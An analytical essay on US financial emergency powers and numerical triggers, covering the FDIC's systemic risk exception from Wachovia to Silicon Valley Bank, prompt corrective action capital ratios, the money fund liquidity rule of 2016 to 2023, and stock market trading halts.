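The Bank Term Funding Program of March 2023 offered banks loans of up to a year so that they could pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), Fed staff concluded that the program met the five requirements of Section 13(3). Circumstances had to be unusual and exigent, and the program had to be open to a broad class of borrowers, protect taxpayers from losses, serve banks that lacked adequate credit elsewhere, and exclude insolvent banks.

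The hard question was again whether the loans were adequately secured. The program valued bonds at face value, though many were worth less on the market, so a bank could borrow more than its collateral would have sold for. The Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover possible losses. Its staff also advised that the risk of runs was a broad threat to financial stability, not one limited to a few regional banks.

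### How often officials have used the systemic risk exception

The Congressional Research Service counts six uses of the exception, five in 2008 and 2009 and one in 2023. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) counted only three by then, because it counted findings that the Treasury Secretary had signed, while the Research Service counts every episode in which officials publicly committed to action that needed the exception.

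| Episode | Announced | Did the Secretary sign a finding? | What the FDIC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | September 29, 2008 | Yes, the same day | Nothing, because another buyer needed no help |
| Guarantees of bank debt and business accounts | October 14, 2008 | Yes, the same day | Guaranteed both, for a fee |
| Citigroup | November 23, 2008 | Yes, on January 15, 2009 | Shared the risk of losses on about $300 billion of assets; never had to pay |
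| Bank of America | January 16, 2009 | No | Nothing; the bank paid to cancel |
| Legacy loans (guarantees for buyers of troubled loans) | March 23, 2009 | None by April 2010 | Ran only a pilot |
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | March 12, 2023 | Yes, one for each bank | Protected all deposits |

Officials made five formal findings in four of the six episodes, including two that the Secretary signed in 2023. In three of the episodes, the assistance that officials announced never took place.

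GAO objected to the two announcements that were made without a finding, calling them "de facto determinations". The two boards had sent the Secretary written recommendations in both cases, but the law's duties of consultation, record-keeping, notice and review don't apply until the Secretary signs. An announcement can affect markets before then. Bank of America agreed to pay the government $425 million to end an arrangement it had never used, because the announcement alone had helped it keep investors' confidence. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the Treasury to give an explanation when it announces such help and then makes no finding.

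The Citigroup finding came nearly two months after the announcement it was supposed to authorize. Citigroup's shares rose 58 percent on the first trading day after the announcement. If the Secretary had concluded in January that the test was not met, he would have had to withdraw a promise that depositors and lenders had relied on since November.

### What persuaded officials in 2008

Officials had good evidence that Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest banking organization, was about to fail. On Friday, September 26, depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion, or 1.4 percent of the bank's domestic deposits, and investors would not renew $1.1 billion of its short-term borrowing. Wachovia told its regulator that without a rescue it could not pay the debts due on Monday morning.

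To apply the exception, the FDIC and the Fed had to judge what would follow from an ordinary resolution of Wachovia, and their best evidence was Lehman's collapse two weeks earlier. After that collapse, 25 managers of money market funds had to protect their investors from losses on Lehman's debt, and at least one fund could not repay its investors in full. Money market funds also held Wachovia's commercial paper. The FDIC and the Fed expected an ordinary resolution to cost the insurance fund nothing, because Wachovia's bondholders and foreign depositors would absorb the losses, but they feared the effect of those losses on lenders to similar banks.

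FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis*, the agency's own history, concedes that officials wanted to find out which debtholders a rescue would benefit and how much it would help, but could not do so in time. Philip Angelides, who led the official inquiry into the crisis, later asked regulators whether they had considered the systemic implications at any time before that weekend. They acknowledged faults, including a lack of data, according to American Banker's *FCIC Challenges Official View of Wachovia's Downfall, Aftermath*. The FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, may also have had doubts. Judicial Watch's *FDIC Documents Indicate Treasury May Have Improperly Pressured Independent FDIC to Accept* quotes a board transcript in which she said she had "acquiesced". Judicial Watch, a campaign group that pursued the documents in court, reads the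 remark as a sign of improper pressure from the Treasury, but Bair may instead have been persuaded by colleagues that refusing was too risky.

Regulators had acted partly on the premise that a buyer would need federal help, because both potential buyers had told them so over the weekend. By Thursday, Wells Fargo had offered seven times Citigroup's price without asking for help. Its offer does not necessarily mean that the alarm was false, because a Treasury tax ruling on Tuesday had made the purchase more attractive, and Wachovia might not have survived until Thursday without Monday's announcement.

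For the October guarantees, officials had to apply the trigger to an entire industry. They reasoned that if banks failed and the FDIC resolved each one at the lowest cost, the losses to investors would cause more banks to fail. The clause reads as if Congress had one failing bank in mind, and GAO found some support for the officials' broader interpretation but also raised questions about it. The evidence was uneven. The gap between what banks paid to borrow from each other and what the Treasury paid, a standard measure of distrust among banks, had passed 4 percentage points. But the FDIC was also worried about withdrawals of uninsured deposits, which it was not tracking, and its officials told GAO that they had relied on anecdotal reports from banks and their supervisors.

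The Citigroup recommendation contained a rare attempt to quantify contagion. The Fed listed the banking organizations that had the most money at stake with Citigroup and estimated that the worst hit could lose about 2.6 percent of its core capital. GAO called this a significant loss, but direct losses of that size would not have caused other banks to fail. The case for the recommendation therefore depended on how frightened investors and depositors would become, and the Fed had no comparable estimate of that.

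### The memorandum of March 12, 2023

The FDIC staff's 2023 case for using the exception is the fullest example of this kind of reasoning. In *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*, Tetrick (2023) argued that the boards and the Treasury Secretary should set aside the least-cost rule for three banks: Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators had closed on Friday; Signature Bank, which they were about to close; and First Republic Bank, which was still open. The FDIC's general counsel signed the memorandum at 4:51 p.m. that Sunday.

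The argument begins with three weaknesses. Deposits across the industry had fallen 2.6 percent in the year to March 1, the sharpest decline since at least 1974. Banks had $620 billion of unrealized losses on securities, mostly because rising interest rates had reduced the value of their bonds. The three banks depended heavily on uninsured depositors, who held about 90 percent of deposits at Signature, 88 percent at Silicon Valley Bank and 68 percent at First Republic.

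Each weakness makes the others more dangerous, because a bank that loses deposits may have to sell bonds early, which turns a paper loss into a real one. Tetrick gave two recent examples. Silvergate, a small California bank, lost 68 percent of its deposits in one quarter and then lost $1 billion selling bonds to repay departing depositors. Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a similar sale, and its chief executive urged customers to "stay calm", which made them withdraw faster.

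He then cited signs that the trouble was spreading. On Friday several other banks with large uninsured deposits had reported heavy withdrawals and difficulty meeting them. Some could not borrow enough against their collateral, and others could not get funding because their bond losses were so large. Shares in regional banks had just had their worst week since 2009.

The staff predicted from this that, if uninsured depositors lost money, customers elsewhere would "likely" withdraw rapidly, "likely resulting in a wave of bank failures". They also expected the surviving banks to lend less and the economy to weaken. They concluded that a least-cost resolution would "almost surely have major systemic effects". The FDIC's board adopted this conclusion in the statute's words. It also found that severe financial conditions threatened many insured banks. That is the test for an older power to assist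 banks and is not part of the exception.

The data behind this argument show that banks were vulnerable and that a run had begun at some of them, but not how far the run would have gone. The industry figures are totals, so they could reflect small losses at thousands of banks or large losses at a few dozen. The shares of uninsured deposits are given only for the three banks already in trouble, not for the ones the staff expected to fail next.

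Tetrick never defined "serious" or said how many bank failures would make a "wave". He gave no probability, and his language moves between "could", "likely" and "almost surely" within a few pages. The memorandum's figures imply that the three banks had about $354 billion of uninsured deposits, but the staff did not estimate the size of the first shock, the losses to those depositors. They only called the losses significant.

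Some of Tetrick's sentences appear to come from the 2008 Wachovia memorandum, in which FDIC staff warned that a sudden failure could "lead investors to reassess the risk in U.S. commercial banks more broadly". His version differs only in spelling out "United States". He also cited "instability in the bank debt market", which led to the guarantees of October 2008 but was hardly the problem in 2023. Staff understandably started from an old document on a Sunday afternoon, and precedent can give a vague standard a settled meaning. But Wachovia had about $800 billion of assets and Signature had $110 billion. A warning that fits both banks equally well gives little guidance on how large a bank has to be before its failure is dangerous.

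Staff had written in the memorandum that any least-cost resolution of the three banks would bring significant losses to uninsured depositors. First Republic's later sale showed that this claim was too broad. The exception applies only to banks in receivership, so the FDIC's board limited its recommendation to banks being placed there, and First Republic stayed open. When regulators closed it on May 1, they sold it to JPMorgan, which took on all the deposits. The FDIC said that the sale complied with the least-cost rule, and uninsured depositors lost nothing. Conditions were calmer by then, so this does not prove that the same sale was possible in March.

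### What GAO made of the 2023 finding

Officials knew more that weekend than the memorandum contains. GAO reviewed the agencies' records and grouped their reasons into six bases for the recommendation:

- **Deposit outflows.** Supervisors collected live reports of withdrawals from regional and very large banks.
- **Liquidity pressure.** FDIC examiners were in frequent contact with the banks at most risk, and the Fed tracked how much banks were borrowing from it.
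- **Reduced credit availability.** Some banks were replacing deposits with more expensive funding, and staff knew from earlier crises that banks in this position lend less.
- **Corporate disruptions.** Many uninsured depositors were businesses, which might miss payroll if they lost access to their money even briefly.
- **Reduced market confidence.** Investors were demanding more to lend to regional banks and to insure their debt against default.
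- **Broader negative economic effects.** Staff inferred these from the other five, from economic theory and from past experience.

The six arguments on the list mostly form one chain, in which withdrawals strain a bank's cash, a bank short of cash lends less, and the economy suffers. If the run had stopped by itself on Monday, most of the later arguments would have failed together. The evidence was strongest for the withdrawals, which supervisors were watching as they happened, and weakest for the harm to the economy.

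Both boards voted unanimously for the recommendation. After doing their own analysis and speaking to asset managers, venture capital firms and other banks, the Treasury's staff advised that a least-cost resolution was highly likely to impose losses on uninsured depositors, and that this "could" lead depositors at other banks to withdraw. As in the FDIC's memorandum, officials were more confident about the losses than about the withdrawals.

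GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions likely helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed in the first week after the guarantee and stabilized in the second. But GAO could not separate the guarantee's effect from that of the Fed's lending program, which the government announced the same evening, and it could not know what depositors would have done without either. The cost of insuring against a default by banks similar to the two that failed, which reflects how likely investors think a default is, kept rising until the end of March.

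Several of GAO's measures suggest a fairly mild shock. Expected stock market volatility rose less than it had on several occasions in 2022, and a broad index of financial conditions stayed looser than its average since 1971 even while the banks were failing. A critic can fairly ask how serious the effects would have been without the guarantee. But most of these readings come from days when investors already knew about the guarantee, and a national index may barely register a run on a few dozen midsize banks. The measures therefore can't establish whether officials prevented a disaster or overestimated the risk of one.

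GAO released a preliminary account in April 2023 and published this review in January 2025, 22 months after the finding. Under the deadlines Congress set in 2026, GAO's second report would have been due about eight months after the finding. The FDIC was still revising its estimate of the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors, which fell from $19.2 billion in mid-2024 to $16.7 billion in the latest figure.

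### Did officials stretch the words?

William Poole, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis for ten years, thinks the Fed abused its emergency powers in 2008. He compares the Fed to a police officer, who normally needs a warrant to search a house but may enter without one if he has good reason to believe that a crime is happening inside, because there is no time to find a judge. Similarly, Poole argues, the Fed may act alone when Congress has no time to act. He accepts that Bear Stearns and AIG were such emergencies, whether or not the rescues were wise, but he does not think the commercial paper program met the same test. The Fed announced the program on October 7 and made its first loans about three weeks later, which was longer than Congress had needed to pass the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program. Poole says that if there was an emergency, it was that Congress might refuse,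 and that this does not entitle the Fed to act.

He makes the same complaint about the Fed's purchases of mortgage-backed securities, which reached $1.25 trillion. The Fed made these purchases under its ordinary power to buy securities, so they do not bear on the meaning of "unusual and exigent".

His argument is somewhat stronger because Congress was already legislating on the crisis, and the Fed could perhaps have asked it for the commercial paper program then. President Bush signed the relief program into law on October 3, the day Fed staff presented their options for commercial paper. A defender of the Fed would answer that a two-week delay is long when companies must replace maturing paper every few days, and that the announcement probably calmed investors well before the first loan.

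Poole's reading also goes further than his own lawyer's. Congress never explained the phrase, so the anonymous memorandum Poole submitted drew on how courts used similar words at the time. In 1911 a federal court in Delaware associated "special and exigent circumstances" with a probability of serious disaster to a company. In 1937 another court held that the Great Depression was a "public exigency" that excused the government from advertising for bids. By then the Depression had lasted most of a decade, and Congress had met every year. These precedents allow for a long emergency and do not require it to end once legislators have had time to respond. The memorandum even suggested that the law might require no more than the Board's assertion that the circumstances exist.

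Poole's rule is probably best read as a proposal for what the phrase should mean. Outsiders could check whether Congress had time to act, but officials would still have to judge how long the markets could go without intervention.

Critics of the 2023 finding say officials acted too early. The Congressional Research Service warns that people with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers" and intervene before they have shown the need. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, blames officials' incentives, since no official wants to be the one who could have stopped a disaster and didn't. A missed crisis can end their careers, while banks pay the levy for an unnecessary guarantee. Intervening too readily also creates moral hazard, since depositors and banks that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

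Cato also pointed to the White House press secretary's statement in May 2023 that the failed banks had "very, very unique vulnerabilities". If they did, depositors should have learned little about other banks from their failure. GAO's figures give the press secretary's claim some support. Between 2018 and 2022 uninsured deposits equaled 70 to 80 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's assets, while the median for banks of similar size was between 31 and 41 percent. But a less exposed bank can still suffer a run, and supervisors had reports of withdrawals at other banks. The press secretary was also speaking seven weeks later, when the government wanted depositors to feel that their own banks were different.

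The unanimous votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because under a vague trigger board members can make the same finding for different reasons. According to Cato, FDIC board member Jonathan McKernan said he voted for the exception to preserve the two banks' operations and their value to a buyer. This is a sensible aim for an agency that sells failed banks, but the statutory test is harm to the economy or the financial system.

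The argument for the officials is that nobody could have written a suitable list of emergencies in advance. In 1991 Congress was dealing with banks and savings associations that had made bad loans and stayed open too long. A list from that year would probably have covered falling property prices and insolvent lenders. It would not have included lenders abandoning an investment bank even though they held collateral, as in 2008, or governments closing much of the economy to slow a virus, as in 2020. The trouble in 2023 centered largely on government-backed bonds, which regulators had long treated as among the safest assets a bank could own. The Congressional Research Service notes that narrower powers might slow the response to the next crisis.

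This is a strong argument for broad wording. It is a weaker excuse for thin reasoning, because officials can apply a broad test and still write down which banks they expect to fail, how likely they think those failures are and what they don't know. Officials lacked much of the information in September 2008, but in March 2023 supervisors had live withdrawal figures from individual banks, and Tetrick's memorandum includes none of them.

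## Numerical triggers and how they performed

Officials applying a numerical trigger compare a measurement with a stated value, and the consequence follows without a memorandum like Tetrick's. One such trigger requires US banking regulators to close weak banks, and another halts trading on stock exchanges. From 2016 to 2023, a third let money market funds restrict withdrawals. Each has been in force during at least one severe crisis.

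### Capital ratios

In 1991 GAO reviewed 72 cases in which regulators had found unsafe practices at banks, and concluded that the regulators should have acted more aggressively in 37 of them. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with a bank's managers, even when the managers left known problems uncorrected. The reform that created the least-cost rule that year also took away some of this discretion. Under a procedure called prompt corrective action, regulators must sort banks into five categories by how much capital they have to absorb losses, and take stricter action when a bank falls into a lower category.

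GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the ratios that applied during the global financial crisis. Tier 1 capital consists mostly of shareholders' equity, and total capital adds weaker items, such as some long-term debt. The risk-based ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond. The leverage ratio uses unweighted assets.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio |
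|---|---|---|---|
| **Well capitalized** | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| **Adequately capitalized** | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| **Undercapitalized** | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| **Significantly undercapitalized** | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| **Critically undercapitalized** | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank that misses a single ratio drops a category. For example, a bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent tier 1 capital is undercapitalized if its leverage ratio is only 3.5 percent. An undercapitalized bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital, and regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalized one within 90 days. Regulators also have discretion to move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard.

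Under *12 USC 1831o*, Congress let regulators set the line anywhere from 2 percent of total assets to 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio. With a 4 percent minimum, the upper limit was 2.6 percent. Regulators chose 2 percent, the lowest figure the law allowed. They have since revised the higher categories, but FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) still gives 2.0 percent.

The threshold leaves little room for error in a bank's accounts. A bank with $1 billion of assets has $20 million of equity when it reaches the threshold. If its loans are worth 3 percent less than their book value, it is already insolvent.

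### How late the ratios were

GAO found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010, and that 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering those categories, so about 92 percent of the failures came after the trigger was met. There were few obvious false alarms. By the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 banks were open, adequately capitalized and off the FDIC's list of problem banks. Of the others that had not failed, 223 were still in trouble and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund.

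By these counts the ratios identified failing banks well, but too late to prevent losses to the fund, which was the procedure's main purpose. All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for banks that failed without meeting the trigger. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the procedure reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

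A loss of more than a quarter of a bank's assets is hard to reconcile with accounts that had shown positive equity not long before. Some of the gap probably arose because a failed bank's loans are hard to sell in a recession, but much of it must have been losses that the bank had not yet recorded. A lender records losses slowly, because its capital falls only after borrowers have missed payments and the bank has then accepted that it will not get all its money back.

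GAO tested whether measures from earlier in this process would have given more warning. At the end of 2007, overdue and similarly troubled loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1 percent at healthy banks. GAO also built a statistical model that combined capital with earnings, troubled loans, easily sold securities, unstable funding and the concentration of a bank's lending. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that would fail without meeting the capital trigger, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks.

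A trigger based on such a model would make regulators act sooner, but also against many more banks that would survive. If the 20 percent estimate is accurate, four out of five banks with that score will still be open a year later. That error rate would be acceptable for sending in examiners but far too high for closing banks. GAO recognized the problem and noted that healthy banks might also take costly, unnecessary steps to avoid a more sensitive trigger.

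Regulators already had much of this information. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median bank on a list had been there for 631 days. In many of these cases, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or met the capital trigger. GAO had described much the same problem in 1991. Officials who can see that a bank is deteriorating may still put off acting until a rule forces them to.

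The regulators valued the procedure mainly as a way to force a decision. They told GAO that it helped state officials close banks despite pressure to keep them open, and that the 90-day deadline led to higher bids by giving potential buyers time to study a bank. Higher bids should reduce the fund's losses, but GAO could not clearly detect a reduction. The regulators also defended the procedure by saying it was not designed for a downturn as sharp as that of 2008. Nearly half the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters, which is little time to raise new capital even in a good year.

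### Silicon Valley Bank's capital

During the 2008 crisis, capital ratios usually fell before a bank failed, but Silicon Valley Bank's ratios looked healthy when it failed in 2023. According to the Federal Reserve, its parent company had common equity equal to 12.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022. Both the parent and the bank had exceeded every capital minimum since 2017.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general put the bank's equity at $15.5 billion (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), more than 7 percent of its roughly $209 billion of assets and well above the 2 percent line. But the bank also had $15.2 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it had classified as "held to maturity". Accounting rules let a bank value such bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends, and is able, to keep them until the borrower repays. Subtracting these losses would have left about $0.3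 billion of equity, or less than 0.2 percent of assets. If the bank could have used the losses to reduce its taxes, perhaps $4 billion would have remained, still only about 2 percent.

The bank also left a smaller loss on its available-for-sale bonds out of its regulatory capital, as banks of its size were allowed to do. Including that loss would have lowered the parent's capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, which was still comfortable.

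The case for this treatment is reasonable if depositors stay. A government bond pays in full at maturity, and a ratio that followed every change in bond prices might force regulators to act against banks that were in no danger of having to sell. But Silicon Valley Bank's customers, whose money was mostly uninsured, withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and asked for another $100 billion the next day, together about 86 percent of the bank's deposits. A run that fast can be over before regulators see new capital ratios, since they normally receive the figures once a quarter.

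A ratio designed to measure the danger of a run might not have done better. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress. The Fed later calculated two versions for the parent company, though neither was a legal requirement for it at the time. For February 2023, the company would have passed the reduced version, which counts only 70 percent of the expected outflow, with 102.5 percent. It would have failed the full version with 82.6 percent, a shortfall of about $14 billion. Even that amount would have covered only a third of the withdrawals on March 9. The full ratio would have revealed a weakness at the bank, but it was based on withdrawals much slower than those that occurred.

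Fed staff had a better measure, the ratio of banks' unrealized bond losses to their capital. In their June 2022 ranking, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one of the highest ratios and was larger than any bank ranked above it. But the legal trigger used a different measure of capital, so the ranking did not require anyone to act.

### Money funds and the 30 percent line

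Prime money market funds, which make short-term loans mainly to companies and banks, suffered a run after Lehman's collapse in 2008. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required them to keep at least 30 percent of their assets in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, most government debt and anything else that turns into cash within a week.

A rule that the SEC adopted in 2014, effective in 2016, made the same number a trigger. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30 percent, its board could suspend withdrawals for up to 10 business days, charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent, or do both. These measures were optional, but a smaller fee became the default below 10 percent. SEC Chair Mary Jo White argued that these powers would reduce the risk of runs. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to leave before a fund could use them. Two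 of the five commissioners voted against the rule.

Stein seems to have been right. In the two weeks from March 9, 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread, institutional investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds, about 30 percent of the money they had there.

Investors have an incentive to leave early because each withdrawal paid from a fund's liquid assets brings the fund closer to the 30 percent line. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $40 million is in weekly liquid assets, and it pays departing investors from that $40 million. After $10 million of withdrawals, it has $30 million of liquid assets out of $90 million, or 33 percent. It reaches the 30 percent line after $14.3 million of withdrawals. A fund that started with $35 million of liquid assets would reach it after $7.1 million. In March 2020 prime funds were losing about 3 percent of their money a day, so the first fund would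 have reached the line in about five days and the second on the third day. A company that needed its cash for wages therefore had good reason to leave on the first day.

*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation by comparing funds with different shares of weekly liquid assets. In the month before the crisis, the share made no detectable difference to withdrawals. During the run, a fund whose share was 6.5 percentage points lower than another's lost about 0.9 percentage points more of its money each day. This effect was strongest at funds with shares below 40 percent, which were closest to the threshold.

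Investors might simply have been avoiding funds that were short of cash. To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues also looked at daily liquid assets, which turn into cash within one day. Funds published this figure every day too, and it should arguably matter more to a worried investor, but it could not trigger a suspension or a fee. It had no detectable effect on withdrawals. This is probably their best evidence that investors were reacting to the risk of a suspension or fee rather than to a shortage of cash.

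They also found that weekly liquid assets made little difference during the 2008 run, before the rule existed. This comparison is less convincing on its own, because funds did not have to publish the figure daily in 2008, so investors could hardly have reacted to it as closely. Institutional investors also withdrew about 30 percent of their money in the 2008 run, over a similar period, so the evidence does not establish that the later run would have been smaller without the rule. The rule may still have affected which funds lost the most and how quickly investors left.

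Only one fund crossed the threshold. It neither suspended withdrawals nor charged a fee, but investors kept leaving and it decided to close in July. The damage therefore came from the possibility of a suspension or fee, since no board imposed either. The rule also made the liquid assets less useful. A fund is supposed to spend them when investors want their money, but each dollar spent brought the fund closer to the threshold and frightened the remaining investors. The asset manager BlackRock called the ratio an "amber flashing light".

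The run slowed after the Fed began lending against the funds' assets on March 23. Li and colleagues, who all worked at the Fed, found that US prime funds recovered faster than offshore dollar funds that held similar assets but could not use the program. The SEC had introduced its reforms partly so that money funds could survive a crisis without emergency help, but the funds needed that help in 2020.

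In July 2023 the SEC removed the link between the 30 percent threshold and restrictions on withdrawals, along with the boards' power under the rule to suspend withdrawals. It raised the required minimum of weekly liquid assets to 50 percent. It also created a new trigger for institutional prime funds, which generally must charge a fee when net withdrawals in one day exceed 5 percent of a fund's assets. The fee is meant to match the cost of selling assets to meet that day's withdrawals. Under the old rule, the first investors to leave paid nothing and later ones risked being unable to withdraw. An investor can still try to leave before a 5 percent day, but she gains less by doing so because those who leave on that day cover the costs they cause. The new fee applied only from October 2024, so the 2020 run provides no evidence of how well it works.

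### Halting the stock market

Exchanges in the United States halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day. The halts are automatic, so no official has to determine that there is a panic.

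The 7 percent halt took effect on four days in March 2020. The index fell 7 percent within minutes of the opening on March 9, 12 and 16, and in the early afternoon on March 18. It closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 percent on those days. Prices kept falling after three of the halts, but the day's loss never reached 13 percent.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the organizations that run the halts, so its verdict isn't independent, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without a pause. Still, trading resumed each time, and investors didn't rush to sell before the next threshold. That was a modest success but a clear improvement on what happened in China.

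China introduced a similar rule at the start of 2016, using an index of 300 large companies. A move of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent stopped it for the rest of the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent in about six minutes. On January 7 the index fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7 percent about two minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

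The regulator said the rule had a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early and so cause it. The currency was also falling that week, and investors expected a ban on share sales by large shareholders to end. But these other reasons to sell do not easily explain why prices fell the last 2 percent in only minutes after each pause.

China and the United States used the same index-based design, with a 15-minute pause before the final closure. In China, the pause came when the market was only 2 percentage points from closing for the day, so an investor who wanted cash that day had good reason to spend the pause preparing to sell. In the United States, the market still had 13 percentage points to fall before it would close, so an investor who waited probably risked nothing worse than another 15-minute pause. China's thresholds were also too close together for such a volatile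 market, where the index had fallen by more than 5 percent on several days the previous summer.

American exchanges also made mistakes before settling on 7, 13 and 20 percent. Their first halts, introduced after the crash of 1987, were triggered by falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones index. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was about 12 percent. By October 1997 the index had almost quadrupled, but the exchanges had raised the first trigger only to 350 points, by then less than 5 percent. On October 27 the index fell that far, and the exchanges halted trading for half an hour. Less than half an hour after they reopened, the index reached the second trigger, 550 points, and the market closed early, down only 7 percent.

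The exchanges then adopted percentage triggers, starting at 10 percent. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent within the day, much of it in a few minutes, before largely recovering, but the fall was too small to trigger a halt. The exchanges had raised the trigger after the false alarm of 1997, and they later lowered it to its present level partly because trading had not halted in 2010. They could adjust the numbers this way partly because a trading halt is a mild measure and the mistakes were easy to see.

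### Why a known line changes behavior

Investors can anticipate any published trigger, and their early reactions may change the quantity it measures. The effect depends on whether the official action helps or hurts them.

Suppose a law requires regulators to inject public money into a bank whenever its share price falls below $5. The shares are worth $4 without the injection and $6 with it. If investors expect the injection, they will pay $6, but at that price there will be no injection and the shares are worth only $4. If investors pay $4 instead, regulators must inject the money and the shares are worth $6. Investors will be wrong at either price, so regulators have no stable price to use.

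Now suppose the action hurts shareholders. For instance, a bank's shares are worth $6 without restrictions and $4 with them. If investors expect no action, they pay $6 and regulators do nothing, as expected. If investors expect the restrictions, they pay $4, which meets the trigger, and regulators impose the restrictions, as expected. Whether regulators penalize the bank therefore depends only on what investors believe.

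Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang proved a general version of this result in a 2015 paper on bank bonds that convert into shares when the bank's share price falls to a set level. They found that there may be no equilibrium price or several, and that a single price is guaranteed only if investors expect the conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders. But a conversion that transfers no value cannot be used to punish shareholders or managers for taking too much risk.

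Officials who use discretion instead of a fixed trigger face a related problem, which Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analyzed in 2010. Suppose regulators aren't bound by a $5 rule but watch a bank's share price and help the bank when they think it is weak. At a price of $6, the bank may be sound and worth $6 without help, or it may be worth $4 with investors adding $2 for the help they expect. The price therefore loses some of its information once officials start using it. Bond and his coauthors concluded that market prices remain useful to officials who also have their own information, such as examiners' reports, because they can then tell some of these cases apart.

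The money fund rule resembled the harmful case, although it used a ratio instead of a price. Investors who feared a suspension withdrew their money, which lowered the ratio and made a suspension possible. China's closure worked similarly, since selling moved the index toward the level that would halt trading. In both cases, the people whom the action could hurt were able to move the measurement within minutes or days.

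Bank capital ratios are much less exposed to this problem. Investors who expect a bank to become undercapitalized can sell its shares, but that does not directly change the equity in its accounts. The slow accounting that delayed the trigger in 2008 also makes it hard for a panic to set it off. Replacing accounting figures with market prices would give an earlier warning, but nervous investors could then set off the trigger by selling.

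Firms can also adjust their size or exposure to stay below a threshold. The Federal Reserve noted that before 2018 some of its strictest requirements applied to companies with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure, and that Silicon Valley Bank's parent might have managed its size and exposure to avoid them had those criteria remained. This is speculation about one company, and weaker evidence than the withdrawals from money funds. Still, a bank may have a strong incentive to keep its foreign exposure at $9.9 billion, even if doing so makes it no safer.

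Thresholds sometimes change firms' behavior in ways regulators want. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often keep extra capital so that they never come close to the thresholds of prompt corrective action. A bank that sells new shares to improve its ratio has more money to absorb losses, but one that improves its ratio by classifying bonds so that losses do not count is no safer. A drafter can therefore ask what a firm could easily do to avoid crossing a threshold, and whether doing it would reduce the danger.

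### Failures that a better number would not fix

In most of these cases, choosing a different value for the failed numerical trigger would have helped only a little.

| Problem | Case | Would a different value have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Late measure** | Capital ratios, 2008 to 2010 | Somewhat. Higher ratios would have prompted earlier action, including at banks that would have recovered. |
| **Wrong measure** | Silicon Valley Bank's capital, 2023 | Hardly. A line above 12 percent would have caught many sound banks as well. |
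| **Anticipation** | Money funds, 2020 | No. With a line at 40 percent, investors would probably have left sooner. |
| **Anticipation** | Chinese share trading, 2016 | Probably. A wider gap before the final closure would have reduced the rush to sell. |
| **Gaming** | Thresholds based on a bank's size | No. Banks could keep below the new threshold instead. |

GAO's survey of 29 specialists from regulators, industry and research also supports this. Of these, 23 wanted to change prompt corrective action. Their first choice was to build more information about each bank's risks into the categories, followed by raising the capital ratios and then adding another trigger, such as the quality of a bank's loans. GAO recommended that regulators consider further triggers, and the regulators generally agreed. But the specialists cautioned that any of these options would depend on the details. GAO's own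 model, for example, identified weak banks early by combining several measures into a probability, but a probability of this kind is harder for a banker to predict and for a court to check than a ratio of 2 percent.

The American trading halts and the duty to close critically undercapitalized banks have the best records, although the closure duty is at most a partial success. In both cases, people gain little by acting just before the threshold is reached. A trader who sells early avoids only a 15-minute wait, and an insured depositor has no reason to leave a bank as its capital falls toward 2 percent of assets.

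Both triggers also measure something close to the problem the action is meant to address. Exchanges pause share trading because share prices have fallen sharply, and regulators close a bank because it has almost no capital left to absorb losses. The money fund ratio was a less direct measure, since a fund could drop below 30 percent by using its liquid assets as intended.

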